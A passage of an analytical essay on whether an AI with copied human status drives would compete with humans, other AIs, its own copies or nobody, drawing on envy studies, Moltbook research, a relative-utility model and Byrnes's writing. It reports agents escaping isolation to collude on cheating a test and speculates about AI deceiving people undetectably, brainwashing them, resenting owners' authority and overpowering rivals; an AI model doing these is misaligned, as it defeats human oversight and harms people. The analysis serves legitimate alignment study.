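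The models also rated how strongly they agreed with statements adapted from questionnaires about human envy. On one questionnaire, which ran from 1 to 7, their averages lay between 4.73 and 6.73, which suggests strong envy. In response to a statement that it was hard to bear GPT-5-mini being more intelligent, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating." Human writing contains many proud and jealous fictional machines, and a model asked to speak as an AI overtaken by a rival may be continuing that kind of story. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may report emotions they do not have, and that questionnaires designed for humans may not measure the same thing in a machine.

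A model can also represent envy without feeling any. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models encode the jealousy that comes from social comparison. It focuses on two conditions that psychologists think produce this jealousy, which are that the other person is superior and that the comparison concerns something that matters to one's sense of self. A language model needs to represent these conditions to predict what a jealous character will do next, just as a novelist needs to understand them to write one.

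The points game is better evidence than the questionnaires, because some models accepted a loss to hurt a rival. But its instructions presented the task as an evaluation and showed each model whether it was winning and its rival's score, all of which encourage competition. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models that debated one another became boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when the prompt put them under competitive pressure. Without an explicit prompt to compete, they boasted a little but otherwise hardly seemed competitive. More capable models were not consistently more competitive. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) likewise describes competition as emerging when researchers give agents scarce resources or conflicting goals.

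Even if the envy were real, these tests could not show whether a model's reference group was other AIs, because the other player was always an AI. Ramamoorthy and colleagues deliberately compared models with equals, reasoning that a model's responses to a human might come from its training to follow instructions. To find out whom a model competes with, researchers would have to repeat the points game with the other player labelled as a human, and without telling the model that it was in a contest. If the model gave up points to stay ahead of AIs but not of humans, that would be much stronger evidence that its reference group was other AIs.

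### Rank on a network of agents

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment while humans watch, comes closer to a society in which AIs could develop their own ranking. Several researchers who studied it in 2026 found extreme inequality. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reported a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for participation, where 0 means all agents contribute equally and 1 means a single agent contributes everything. That is higher than the Gini coefficient for income in practically any country. Ten communities held 85.1% of all posts.

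The attention agents receive is more relevant to their status than how much they post. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that inequality on the site came more from who received attention than from how often particular pairs of agents interacted. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) measured an agent's influence by its connections to other well-connected agents. It found a small core of influential agents surrounded by many peripheral ones, which it calls a hierarchical structure.

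*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reached a different conclusion by following the network from day to day. The most influential agents changed rapidly, and influence did not build up over time. When the researchers posted questions asking which users were influential, the agents disagreed and often relied on references they had made up.

The findings are compatible, because a network can be very unequal every day and still have no lasting elite. If a different pupil got most of the attention at a school each day, and nobody remembered the day before, a one-time visitor would see a hierarchy, but the pupils would have no ranking to fight over. Byrnes describes status as a shared understanding of who can lead, which the agents on Moltbook do not seem to have had. This may be partly because, as the study found, they had no shared memory of their society. Agents with better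 memory might develop a stable ranking.

It is also unclear how much of the activity on Moltbook came from the agents themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites a security report that calls it "the AI social network any human can control". People could have written some of the posts or told their agents to write them, and an agent that seeks followers because its owner told it to is pursuing status for its owner.

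Elsewhere, AIs have cooperated extensively without any sign that they were ranking themselves against one another. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to use a common message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), who reported on the same investigation for Redwood Research, writes that they used the board to help one another cheat on a test.

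## Would a superhuman agent rank itself against humans, and what would follow if it did?

An AI with status drives copied from people would care about its standing, unlike present systems, which probably do not. Humans would surround it from the start, as its builders, owners and customers. But it would soon be so much more capable that it might never measure itself against them, or might stop doing so.

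### Why humans might be too far below to count

A comparison can matter to an agent because the agent learns from it or has something to lose. On Festinger's theory, an AI far ahead of humans would learn almost nothing from outdoing them. It would also have nothing to lose, since a mathematician who takes a year to prove what the AI can prove in a second could double her output and still be nowhere near it.

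This argument is strongest for an AI that is already far ahead of humans. During development, it would probably go through a period when it was about as able as the people training it, and Festinger's theory predicts that it would compare itself keenly with them then. If the AI formed lasting habits during that period, as calves seem to, it might keep competing with humans long after it had any reason to. How likely that is depends partly on the length of the period, which could be short in Byrnes's scenario because he expects a working brain-like AGI to have straightforward ways of becoming far more powerful.

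The argument also depends on the AI ranking itself by ability. People rank one another by wealth, authority, fame and other things, and a superhuman AI might not lead in all of them.

### Why humans might count anyway

An AI that learned from human books and conversation would learn what deserves admiration from them too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur because his friends and favourite celebrities think highly of connoisseurs. An AI might similarly come to want a famous mathematics prize or the largest fortune in the world, and it could hardly pursue such goals without noticing which humans had already achieved them. This alone is a weak reason to expect it to rank itself against humans, though, because pupils often keep a teacher's standards after they have stopped competing with the teacher.

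Humans might also be the only others a superhuman agent could compare itself with. A singleton would have no equal, and the first AGI might be in that position for months. The bulls reared alone with people suggest that an urge to compete may be directed at whoever is there.

The most durable reason for a superhuman AI to rank itself against humans is that they would still outrank it in some respects. A company would own it, a manager could give it orders, and a court could decide what happened to it. Becoming more intelligent would not automatically change any of this. A superhuman AI owned by a company would be an extreme case of Hyman's well-schooled man in a lowly job, and it might envy its owners' authority as Hadrian envied the craftsmen's skill.

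A superhuman AI therefore seems unlikely to compete with humans over who is smarter, and considerably more likely to object to their authority over it. Both judgments are extrapolations from people and animals.

### What a human's loss would be worth

A simple model shows what humans would have at stake. It is an illustration, similar to the functions economists use for people who care about relative income. Suppose the AI's utility, or how well things are going by its own lights, is

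U = x + β[w₁(x − x₁) + w₂(x − x₂) + …]

Here x is the AI's own position, such as its wealth, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the positions of the others it compares itself with. The number β measures how much it cares about relative standing, and each w is the weight it gives to one of the others.

Let the AI have 1,000 units, a rival AI 990, and a human named Ana 10. Set β at 0.5, the rival's weight at 0.9 and Ana's at 0.1. The AI's utility is then

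1,000 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 990) = 1,054.

If Ana loses one unit, the AI's lead over her grows from 990 to 991 and its utility rises by βw, or 0.05, to 1,054.05. If the rival loses one unit instead, the AI's utility rises by 0.45, because the rival's weight is nine times as large.

In this version of the model, being far behind does not protect Ana. The AI gains 0.05 from her loss whether she has 10 units or 900. Being far behind could protect her only by reducing her weight. At a weight of zero, the AI gains nothing by harming her.

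However, the AI would spend at most a third of a unit to destroy everything Ana has. Each unit it spends lowers its utility by 1.5, since it loses the unit and half a unit's worth of lead over the others. To break even, it would have to destroy 30 of Ana's units for each one it spent, and she has only 10.

Taking her money would be far more attractive. If the AI took one unit from Ana and kept it, its utility would rise by 1.55, of which 1 would come from the unit itself, 0.5 from its improved lead over everyone, and 0.05 from Ana being worse off. Most of the danger to her property would come from the AI wanting more for itself, which it might do even if it had no interest in status.

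The AI's comparison of itself with Ana matters more when it could help her. Suppose a project would earn the AI 3 units and Ana 100. The AI gains 4.5 from its own earnings and loses 5 because Ana has moved closer to it, so it turns the project down even though the project would make both of them richer. Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez found the same reluctance in people competing near the top of a ranking. An AI like this could withhold a cure because it would bring humans closer to the AI's own position.

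Sympathy could reverse the result. If the AI also values each unit Ana gains at 0.06, the project's net worth to it is 4.5 − 5 + 6 = 5.5. It would welcome her gains whenever its sympathy per unit exceeded βw. An AI could thus compete with humans and still be good to them if its designers made its sympathy outweigh its concern for status.

### Spite without hatred

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a preference, held for its own sake, for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. They think spite could lead to catastrophic conflict between AIs. The AI in the model is spiteful toward Ana in roughly this sense, because it prefers her to have less even when it gets nothing else from her loss, and it does not need to hate her to prefer this. Byrnes would keep an AGI from seeing anyone as an enemy, but that would not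 remove this preference if the AGI also cared about the size of its lead.

It is uncertain whether copied drives would include such a concern. If Byrnes is right to doubt that people have an innate drive to win, β would be zero in an AI that copied human drives exactly, though the AI might still compete for admiration.

People sometimes harm others at their own expense even when there is no admiration to win. In Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), participants could anonymously give up some of their own money to "burn" one another's. According to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62% did so. When the price of burning rose by 10%, people usually cut their burning by less than 10%. In a related experiment, described in Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, almost half the participants burned money, and they destroyed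 about 23% of what the others had earned.

Zizzo and Oswald found that participants burned more of someone's money the richer or higher-ranking that person was. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, about three-quarters of participants seemed to be "rank egalitarian", which roughly means that they took most from those at the top. At least over small sums in a laboratory, people mainly direct spite at those above them. An AI that was ahead of everyone in everything would have nobody above it to resent.

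People who were ahead still harmed others, however. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2016), experimenters gave some participants an arbitrary advantage. These participants did not care how others had got their money and were more aggressive when the rules allowed stealing. This fits the arithmetic above, where the AI gains about thirty times as much by taking a unit as by destroying one.

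In the model, Ana's position also cannot fall below zero. That is reasonable for wealth, but an AI might compare how well lives are going, and that can be negative. The AI would then gain whenever Ana's life got worse, however bad it already was.

### Counting gaps or counting ranks

An AI might care about relative standing without caring about the size of its lead. Suppose it gets 20 units of utility for each agent it outranks. With the rival and Ana both below it, its utility is 1,000 + 40 = 1,040. If Ana loses everything, its utility stays at 1,040 because she was already below it.

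The AI might also mind being behind but take no pleasure in being ahead. The table compares the three versions, using Ana's weight of 0.1 where weights apply.

| What the AI cares about | Its gain if Ana, far below it, loses one unit | Its gain if Ana, five units above it, loses one unit |
|---|---|---|
| The size of every gap | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only gaps where it is behind | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only rank order | 0 | 0, unless the loss puts her below it |

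In the salary experiment at the University of California, only workers who earned less than their peers reacted, which supports the last two versions better than the first. In both, humans are safe from the AI's status drive as long as they stay well below the AI.

An AI that cared only about rank could ignore humans for years, but it would have a strong motive to prevent any of them from overtaking it, because it would lose a lot of status at once if one did. Humans are unlikely to overtake a superhuman AI with their own minds, but they might enhance themselves or build a more capable AI that answered to them. If the first AI credited the new AI's achievements to the people who built the new one, it could regard those people as rivals, even though none of them could beat it at anything.

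### Keeping humans as inferiors

An AI that enjoyed its lead over humans would lose utility if they disappeared. In the first version of the model, Ana adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 990 = 49.5 to the AI's utility by being so far behind. Reducing her to nothing would add only 0.5 more. If she died and nobody took her place in the comparison, the AI would lose the 49.5, about a hundred times what it could gain by ruining her.

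An AI that ranked itself against humans would want them alive, poor and within view. Its position would resemble that of Hume's slave masters. That preference might prevent human extinction, but few people would consider the result a good future.

Humans could not rely on an AI's desire for inferiors to protect them if other inferiors would satisfy it. The AI might build a million feeble AIs and enjoy outranking them, which would probably take fewer resources than looking after people. Whether this satisfied it would depend on what the instincts it had copied from humans accepted as a fellow being. An AI that responded only to human faces and voices would still need humans, or convincing imitations of them.

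Lower-ranked others are valuable to a winner only if the winner gains something from being ahead. The salary experiment and the laboratory studies give conflicting evidence on whether winners do, so an AI at the top might value the humans below it or ignore them.

The number of humans matters as well. If the AI gave every person a weight of 0.1, eight billion people would together far outweigh any rival AI. It seems more plausible that humanity as a whole would have some small weight. The AI would then gain almost nothing from one person's loss, but it would still gain from anything that lowered the human average. A harmful policy toward all humans would therefore tempt it much more than cruelty to a stranger, though it might give more weight to individuals it knew well, as people do.

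### Taking orders from an inferior

Suppose a brilliant chef works for the heir to a hotel chain. The chef does not compare his cooking with the heir's, because the heir can't cook. But the heir can change the menu, throw away a dish or close the restaurant, and the chef may think about this every day. The gap in skill makes comparing their cooking pointless, but it also makes the heir's authority harder to accept.

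A superhuman AI owned by humans would be in the chef's position. In the version of the model where only shortfalls matter, Ana's lack of skill or wealth would cause the AI no discomfort, but her authority over it would. Suppose Ana has 10 units of authority, the AI has none, and Ana's weight is 0.1 again. The AI's discomfort is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, and each unit of authority Ana lost would reduce it by 0.05 until the two were equal. This version best protects humans' property, but it would give the AI a reason to want humans to have less control over it.

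Its sense of fairness could make this worse. Zizzo and Oswald found that many of those who burned others' money, especially the disadvantaged ones, cared whether the other person deserved it. In the later experiments, where some people received arbitrary advantages, those who had lost out targeted the money others had gained that way. An AI that did most of a company's work might see its owners' shares as undeserved too. Human owners would no doubt answer that they had paid for the AI and taken the risks.

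Open conflict could begin over who makes the decisions. At first the AI might give way to Ana because it feared she would shut it down, or because it admired her. As it grew more capable, it would probably have less to fear from her and less reason to admire her skill.

Designers could not simply copy an aversion to leading from people. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes guesses that no one has such an aversion innately. He thinks some people avoid leading because of its consequences, such as situations they find very unpleasant. If he is right, copying the human reward function would not make an AI want to follow for its own sake. An AI without the drives to be admired and feared could still resist orders that got in its way, but it would have no reason to find them humiliating.

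Many people serve those less able than themselves without resentment. Parents organize their lives around a baby's demands out of sympathy. Generals in democracies take orders from politicians who know far less about war, and many are proud of it, seemingly because they admire a tradition in which good officers obey civilians. An AI could accept human authority in the same way if it took pride in doing so. Whether it did would depend on whose approval had shaped its pride and whether it still cared about that approval.

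### Wanting a rival's good opinion

People often want praise from their competitors. A chess player may value a compliment from the opponent she has just beaten more than one from a spectator who does not know the rules. An AI that competed with humans would already find them worth its attention, so it might also want them to admire it or to think it had won fairly. That desire would give it a reason to treat them well, which an indifferent AI would lack.

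How much good this would do depends on what kind of approval the AI wanted. Byrnes argues that an AI seeking people's immediate approval would become a sycophant, while one seeking their eventual approval would have a reason to brainwash them. He also thinks that powerful people tend to end up among flatterers, partly because they can choose their company and flattery feels good, and partly because their subordinates crave approval from important people. A superhuman AI could choose its company even more freely.

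### Approval when nobody can catch the agent

In his July 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes asks whether approval can restrain an agent with overwhelming power. He says he went back and forth on this for a long time, and he presents his thinking as an argument between a pessimist on one shoulder and an optimist on the other.

The pessimist starts from the idea that people act to gain prestige. A superintelligence with that aim could "brainwash humans into adoring fans" and then alter their brains so that they felt more adulation than any human can now. The pessimist reasons similarly about honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A sufficiently powerful AI could devise undetectable lies, so nothing would deter it from lying. The pessimist concludes that approval produces cooperation only among people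 of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another.

The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which does not aim at any future result. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, but they do not plan to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them, since it does not exist. The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction in which their hero compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

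In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes explains how such pride could work. (IDA is a family of training methods that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed.) Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would then be impressed. But while Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This pushes him away from the plan even if he is sure that the trick would work, though Byrnes says other motives could outweigh it.

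The same arrangement might protect humans from an AI that admired them. But the AI would have to imagine what humans would think of plans they could not understand, such as a proposal in very advanced physics. A commenter made the related objection that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what was good. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. He was not proposing a plan for aligning AI.

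The pessimist in the *Notes* similarly argues that pride may sustain people for a while, but in the long run they need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. People go off the rails when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is a weak precedent for a superintelligence, since he governed one small state among many and could not alter his citizens' brains. The optimist adds that if human pride does need reinforcement from such experiences, programmers might find and change whatever causes the need.

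The pessimist doubts this because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose an AI learns from human reactions which kinds of conduct feel good to it. If it never stops learning, it will eventually face situations, perhaps created by new technology, where people's reactions are no longer a guide to good conduct. If it does stop, its old feelings about honesty may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. The optimist agrees to set the problem aside. Later in the *Notes*, Byrnes leans toward continued learning, as people do, and hopes that the AI would use foresight to preserve its important values. But an AI that kept learning from human reactions would still be affected by its own influence on them.

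The optimist's last argument draws on Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. Yet he feels almost no discomfort disagreeing with someone in public, knowing that they will think less of him, if he is confident that he is right. He fears failing to be honest and correct, in private as well as in public. The optimist also warns against mistaking caution for niceness, because a ruthless AI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

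Byrnes himself concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme imbalances of power, but that they arise only from a certain kind of setup. He distinguishes two ways that pride can form. Bob's pride in his knowledge of wine began with people he admired. Someone else might love the taste of wine first, then come to admire others who share that love, and so become proud of being a connoisseur. Byrnes is more hopeful about the second way. An AI that innately disliked confusion and delighted in understanding might become proud of being truthful, as Byrnes thinks he himself did.

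Byrnes is wary of instilling pride through the approval of people the AI admires, because an AI could win that approval either by being honest or by appearing honest, and he thinks the appearance is easier to learn. The result would be something like a conventional status drive, in an AI that was "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval". If he is right, the AI that cared most about its standing with humans would be the one most likely to deceive them once it could do so safely. He considers pride more reliable when it begins with the AI's own love of understanding, but he admits that he is still hazy about how that love would lead to honesty toward other people.

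## Would it rank itself against other AIs, its own copies, or nobody?

A superhuman AI that had stopped comparing itself with humans could still measure itself against other AIs, unless it was the first of its kind or had got rid of the rest. Some of those AIs might be copies of itself.

### Why other AIs would make natural rivals

Two AIs from competing companies would probably be close in ability, since their builders use similar methods, hardware and data. They would also be the same kind of thing, so both Festinger and Hume would expect them to compare themselves with each other.

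AIs could also measure the gap between them far more exactly than people can. People in an office may argue for years about which of two managers is better, but AIs can take the same test. Suppose one answers 70% of the questions correctly and the other 72%. On a test of 100 questions, the gap typically varies by about 6.4 points through luck alone, so a two-point lead is only weak evidence that one is better. On a test of 10,000 questions, the gap varies by about 0.64 points, and the same lead is very probably real. So AIs that no human could tell apart could still have a definite order. If they reacted as Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez's participants did near the top of a ranking, the one in second place would care about that order.

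Market share is a positional good because shares always add up to 100%, while ability is not, because two AIs can both improve. Computing power is nearly positional in the short run, because two AIs can't both have all of the same chip. But an AI could fight for chips without any interest in status, because chips help with almost any goal.

It is less certain that the AIs would have much contact. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a small group to reach superintelligence before it has finished testing its system, let alone released it. For such an AI, other brain-like AGIs would mainly be a future possibility. It would exist alongside language models, which Byrnes expects to remain useful tools rather than become independent researchers. If he is right, the AI would at first interact with its builders and perhaps its own copies, but if he has underestimated language models, it might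 start out among machines as capable as itself.

Even constant contact might not engage its copied instincts if the other AIs sent only text. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that ordinary machine learning could give an AGI the detectors that people are born with, and that adequate detectors of human speech surely exist already. Such a detector would presumably also respond to a convincing synthetic voice. An AGI might then treat a customer-service assistant with a warm voice as one of its own kind and ignore a much more capable system that communicates by text. How other companies made their products sound would therefore help determine whom it competed with.

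The ignored system could still frustrate the AGI by taking customers or chips from it, as hail frustrates a farmer. But the AGI would mind that system's success only in markets the AGI wanted for itself, whereas it would mind a true rival's success in other markets too.

### What an AI might count as itself

Anyone who has an AI's files can run many copies of it at once. How one copy feels about another's success would depend partly on whether it regards the other as somebody else.

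A company that offers a language model keeps one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and starts a separate instance for each conversation. The instances usually play the same character, with the same name and manner. An AI that identified with its weights would see every instance as itself and would have no reason to envy any of them. An AI that identified with its instance would see the others as separate individuals nearly identical to itself. An AI that identified with its character might even regard a later model with the same name and personality as itself.

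Experiments have not shown whether a current model would rank itself against other AIs, its own copies, or nobody. When Long and Teplica told models that they were playing against themselves, the models' contributions changed, but in no consistent direction.

Unlike present models, a brain-like AGI would keep learning throughout its life, as people do, so its copies would start to diverge as soon as they had different experiences. They would be more like twins than like two conversations with the same chatbot. Two copies might share every memory up to a certain Monday but have different skills, opinions and friends a year later.

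Byrnes's theory suggests how such an AGI might learn to tell itself apart from its copies, although he does not discuss the case. People learn to respond to their own names, and copies might all share a name. Praise for one copy would then please any other that overheard it, at least at first. A man called David who overhears strangers praising another David soon learns that the praise has nothing to do with him. A copy would learn the same if praise for other copies never benefited it. But if the builders rewarded all the copies whenever one of them did well, a copy might go on enjoying praise for the others as its own.

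### Close rivals and identical twins

Abraham Tesser's argument that defeat by someone close hurts most is part of his self-evaluation maintenance model, which he developed in the 1980s to explain when another person's success hurts and when it pleases. The reaction depends on how close the other person is, how well she does, and how much the task matters to our self-image. Suppose Lena's sister wins a piano competition. If Lena does not play, she shares in the glory and enjoys the win more than she would a stranger's. If Lena is a pianist too, her sister's win hurts more than a stranger's would.

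The model also predicts that Lena may respond by seeing less of her sister, deciding that the piano is not so important to her, or trying to close the gap, either by practising or by getting in her sister's way. In 1980 Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested whether people would hold back a friend. Participants in a word game chose clues for a friend and for a stranger. They helped the friend more when the game seemed unimportant, but tended to give the friend harder clues than the stranger when they believed it measured valuable abilities.

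An AI's copies would be as close to it as any agent could be, and they would care about the same tasks. Under Tesser's model, being outdone by a copy would therefore hurt an AI more than being outdone by anyone else.

Identical twins are the nearest human equivalent to an AI's copies, and they do not behave as Tesser's model predicts. *Social Comparison Orientation in Monozygotic and Dizygotic Twins* (Huguet, Carlier et al., 2017) describes research by Noller and colleagues, who asked twins and other same-sex siblings to recall occasions when one had outdone the other. Fraternal twins and ordinary siblings mostly reported what the model predicts. Identical twins tended to be pleased when their twin beat them, even at things that mattered to them. Noller and colleagues thought the closeness of the relationship protected them. However, the evidence consists of memories, and identical twins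 may feel obliged to remember being generous.

Huguet and colleagues gave 147 pairs of Dutch twins, who were 18 on average, a questionnaire about how much they compared themselves with others, then a second version that replaced "others" with "my co-twin". Identical and fraternal twins scored about the same on the general version, but identical twins scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on the co-twin version. Identical twins compared themselves with each other more than with people in general, while fraternal twins did the opposite.

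Huguet and colleagues conclude that identical twins compare themselves with each other out of solidarity. They base this on earlier studies that linked high scores on this questionnaire to empathy and concern for others, but the conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. One item, for instance, is about whether people often compare what they have accomplished in life with what others have, and a jealous person could agree with it as readily as a loving one. The finding on anxiety is better evidence for solidarity. Identical twins who often compared themselves with people in general were more anxious, but comparison with the co-twin had no link to anxiety once the researchers controlled for general comparison.

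Identical twins belong to each other's reference group, but they may not be rivals. Copies of an AI could have the same relationship. They would know they had started out the same, so one copy might take another's success as evidence of what it could do itself.

Twins do fight, though. Fortuna, Goldner and Knafo (2010), in *Twin relationships*, asked the mothers of 1,281 pairs of three-year-old twins how the children got on. The mothers described identical twins as closer to and more dependent on each other than fraternal twins, and reported more conflict and rivalry between twins of the same sex than between a boy and a girl. Being alike may therefore make children both closer and more competitive, perhaps because two girls or two boys more often want the same toy. *Twin rivalry in childhood* attributes some of the rivalry to scarcity, since twins compete from infancy for their parents'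 love and resources. Copies of an AI might similarly compete for their builders' limited time and chips.

### Luck, roles and speed

Because copies would start with the same ability, chance would decide which of them came out ahead. Suppose 100 copies take an exam, and luck spreads their scores around an average of 70 with a standard deviation of 4. The best copy will typically score about 80. If they all take a similar exam, that copy can expect to score 70, like the rest. Copies that understood statistics would learn nothing about their ability from the ranking.

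They might still care about the ranking if the winner gained something lasting from it. Suppose the leader gets 10% more computing power after every round and uses it to stay in the lead. After ten rounds it will have about 2.6 times as much as it started with, and it really will be better than the others.

One twin's dominance over the other can also outlast its cause. Yonat Rum and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have followed 322 identical and 1,199 fraternal twins since the children were three. According to The Jerusalem Post, when only one twin had a developmental condition, parents consistently described the other as dominant throughout childhood, even after treatment had resolved the condition, such as delayed speech. Identical twins had more equal relationships, even when only one of them had a condition. These findings rely on reports from parents, who tend to exaggerate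 the differences between twins and may go on seeing a pattern after it has disappeared. But an AI's builders could make the same mistake, for example if they kept giving the hardest problems to whichever copy had done well on the first day.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out what a society of copies would be like. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, and it would keep that person's drives. Hanson expects employers to make very many copies of a few highly productive people. Copies of the same person would form a clan, whose members would trust one another and protect a shared reputation. Much of the competition would then be between clans. An AI with instincts copied from humans might similarly be loyal to its own copies and rank them as a group against another company's AIs.

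Hanson also expects speed to be a mark of status. A fast em costs more to run than a slow one, and he thinks bosses would run faster than their subordinates, so speed would go with wealth and authority. Two equally talented copies could end up in very different positions. If one ran ten times as fast as the other, it would wait what felt like ten minutes for a reply that took the slower copy one minute. This would meet Hume's conditions for envy, since the faster copy would resemble the slower one in almost everything but rank. Hanson's forecasts rest on economics and on studies of human societies, and no society of copies exists to check them against.

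An AI could also seek approval from its own copies. A commenter on Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* suggested that people seek approval from the whole group they identify with, as well as from individuals. The commenter then asked what would happen if Agent-3, an AI in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, came to want approval from all its other copies instead of from humans, and the copies' values drifted. Copies would be a poor check on one another because each would tend to admire what the others admired, so they might all approve of a shared mistake.

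### Why Byrnes mostly expects a singleton

An AI might have no peers of any kind. Byrnes mostly has such a singleton in mind because he thinks the first superintelligence could crush or co-opt all its competitors if it chose to.

His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* starts from what he calls "free energy", opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used, such as chips that nobody has hacked or secured and people whom nobody has manipulated or protected from manipulation. A situation may offer a superintelligence many such opportunities even if it offers a human none. He expects brain-like AI to go from nearly useless to superintelligent within two years, and possibly much faster, so a huge number of these opportunities would appear almost at once.

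Byrnes argues that a superintelligence could outbid or overpower weaker AIs even if they had already used up most of the opportunities. If progress came in three steps, or five, he thinks at least one step would still be big enough for the AI that took it to overwhelm every earlier AI. He also thinks that power would bring more power, because the first AI to steal some chips would be better at stealing more.

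This depends on AI improving very fast and needing little computing power. If it improved in many small steps that each required an enormous data centre, a few companies' AIs might stay roughly level for years. Byrnes acknowledges that his view is unpopular.

An AI with such an advantage would not have to remain a singleton. Byrnes imagines one that protects the world against other powerful AIs and then deletes itself, or one that gathers power and hands it to a person or institution.

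A singleton might also contain many minds that could compare themselves with one another. Byrnes describes superintelligence as like a million very fast, "telepathic" clones of the mathematician John von Neumann. If the clones always acted together, outsiders would have to deal with them as one agent. If they also shared every thought, no clone could keep an ambition secret or claim an idea as its own, so they would probably have little to compete over. If they shared only some of their thoughts, they could develop ranks and roles like members of one of Hanson's clans.

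### Comparison with the past and the dead

If a singleton had no internal divisions and no longer compared itself with humans, it would seldom get the reward of being admired or feared, but it might still want it. People who go without company for a long time often become lonely, and Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit in the brain. He sees no use for that circuit in an AGI, but a team that copied human drives indiscriminately would copy it too.

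Someone without peers can compare themselves with their own past. In 1977 the psychologist Stuart Albert adapted Festinger's theory to people's comparisons of themselves at different times. A runner who trains alone, for example, can still try to beat last year's times. *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am* (Morina, 2021) likewise treats comparison with other people as only one of several kinds that shape how people see themselves, and argues that self-perception is not an accurate biography. Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found in 2001 that people tend to look down on their earlier selves and to believe they have improved even when their own earlier ratings show no change. A singleton with exact records of its past could not flatter itself so easily, so it would have to actually improve to compare well with its earlier self.

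A singleton that measured itself against its own past could face a very demanding standard. Suppose it is satisfied only if it has 10% more knowledge, wealth or computing power than it had a year earlier. After 50 years it will need about 117 times as much as it started with. This would be an odd kind of status drive, since status is standing in the eyes of others, but it could make the AI as ambitious as a real competitor would.

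People also compare themselves with the dead, although Aristotle thought they did not compete with the dead. According to Plutarch, Julius Caesar was in Spain, reading about Alexander the Great, when he burst into tears. He told his friends that Alexander at his age had been king of many peoples, while he had not yet done anything brilliant. Plutarch says that near the end of Caesar's life, when he had won the civil war and was planning to invade Parthia, he was competing with himself as if with another man, trying to outdo what he had already achieved.

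Plutarch wrote about 150 years later and may have embellished the stories. Caesar also still had Romans around him whose opinion he cared about, and a singleton might have nobody like that. But the stories suggest that an ambition formed among rivals can survive their defeat.

A singleton could find it harder than Caesar did to envy the dead, since every dead human and every earlier AI would have achieved less than it had. But Caesar compared what he and Alexander had done by the same age, and a singleton could similarly adjust for the resources each had used. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so an AI that judged itself by its discoveries per unit of energy might find itself well behind Isaac Newton. Nothing obliges it to adjust the comparison this way, but people who want to compete are good at finding ways to make a contest fair.

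### An imagined audience

A person can also want the good opinion of someone who will never give it. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes gives the example of a string theorist whose self-image comes partly from admiring a cartoon character, or Jesus. Neither could evaluate a string theory paper, but the researcher might still be proud of working in a way they would approve of. A singleton could similarly care what its builders would have thought of it, long after they died.

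One commenter doubted that the imagined approval of fictional or historical characters is a strong motive. He could not think of anybody working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was driven mainly by it, and he thought such people mostly wanted approval from living people. Byrnes replied that a few cases are enough to show what a brain can do. That is a sensible answer if the goal is to find mechanisms to copy, but it does not help predict what an AI would do if its designers had copied the usual human mixture of motives, in which imagined approval is apparently the weaker motive.

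The motive also depends on past experience. Byrnes thinks people develop a self-image through a lifetime of actual approval, so an AI that had never dealt with anyone it admired would probably have nobody whose approval it could imagine. A singleton trained through conversation with people would remember some who could fill that role, but its reactions to them might fade over the years unless its predictors stopped learning while it was only imagining.

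The singleton would also have much control over its audience. Over time, it could come to admire stricter judges or more indulgent ones, and there might be nobody whose objections it would listen to.

### Making peers or preventing them

A singleton that wanted companions could create them. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was. A singleton could make itself a sparring partner in the same way and switch it off afterward.

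A partner like that might not satisfy a drive copied from humans. If the singleton could delete its companion at will, it might value the companion's praise about as little as Byrnes's son valued praise from the four-year-old who idolized him. To make the praise worth having, the singleton would have to give its companion real power, and then the companion could become a threat.

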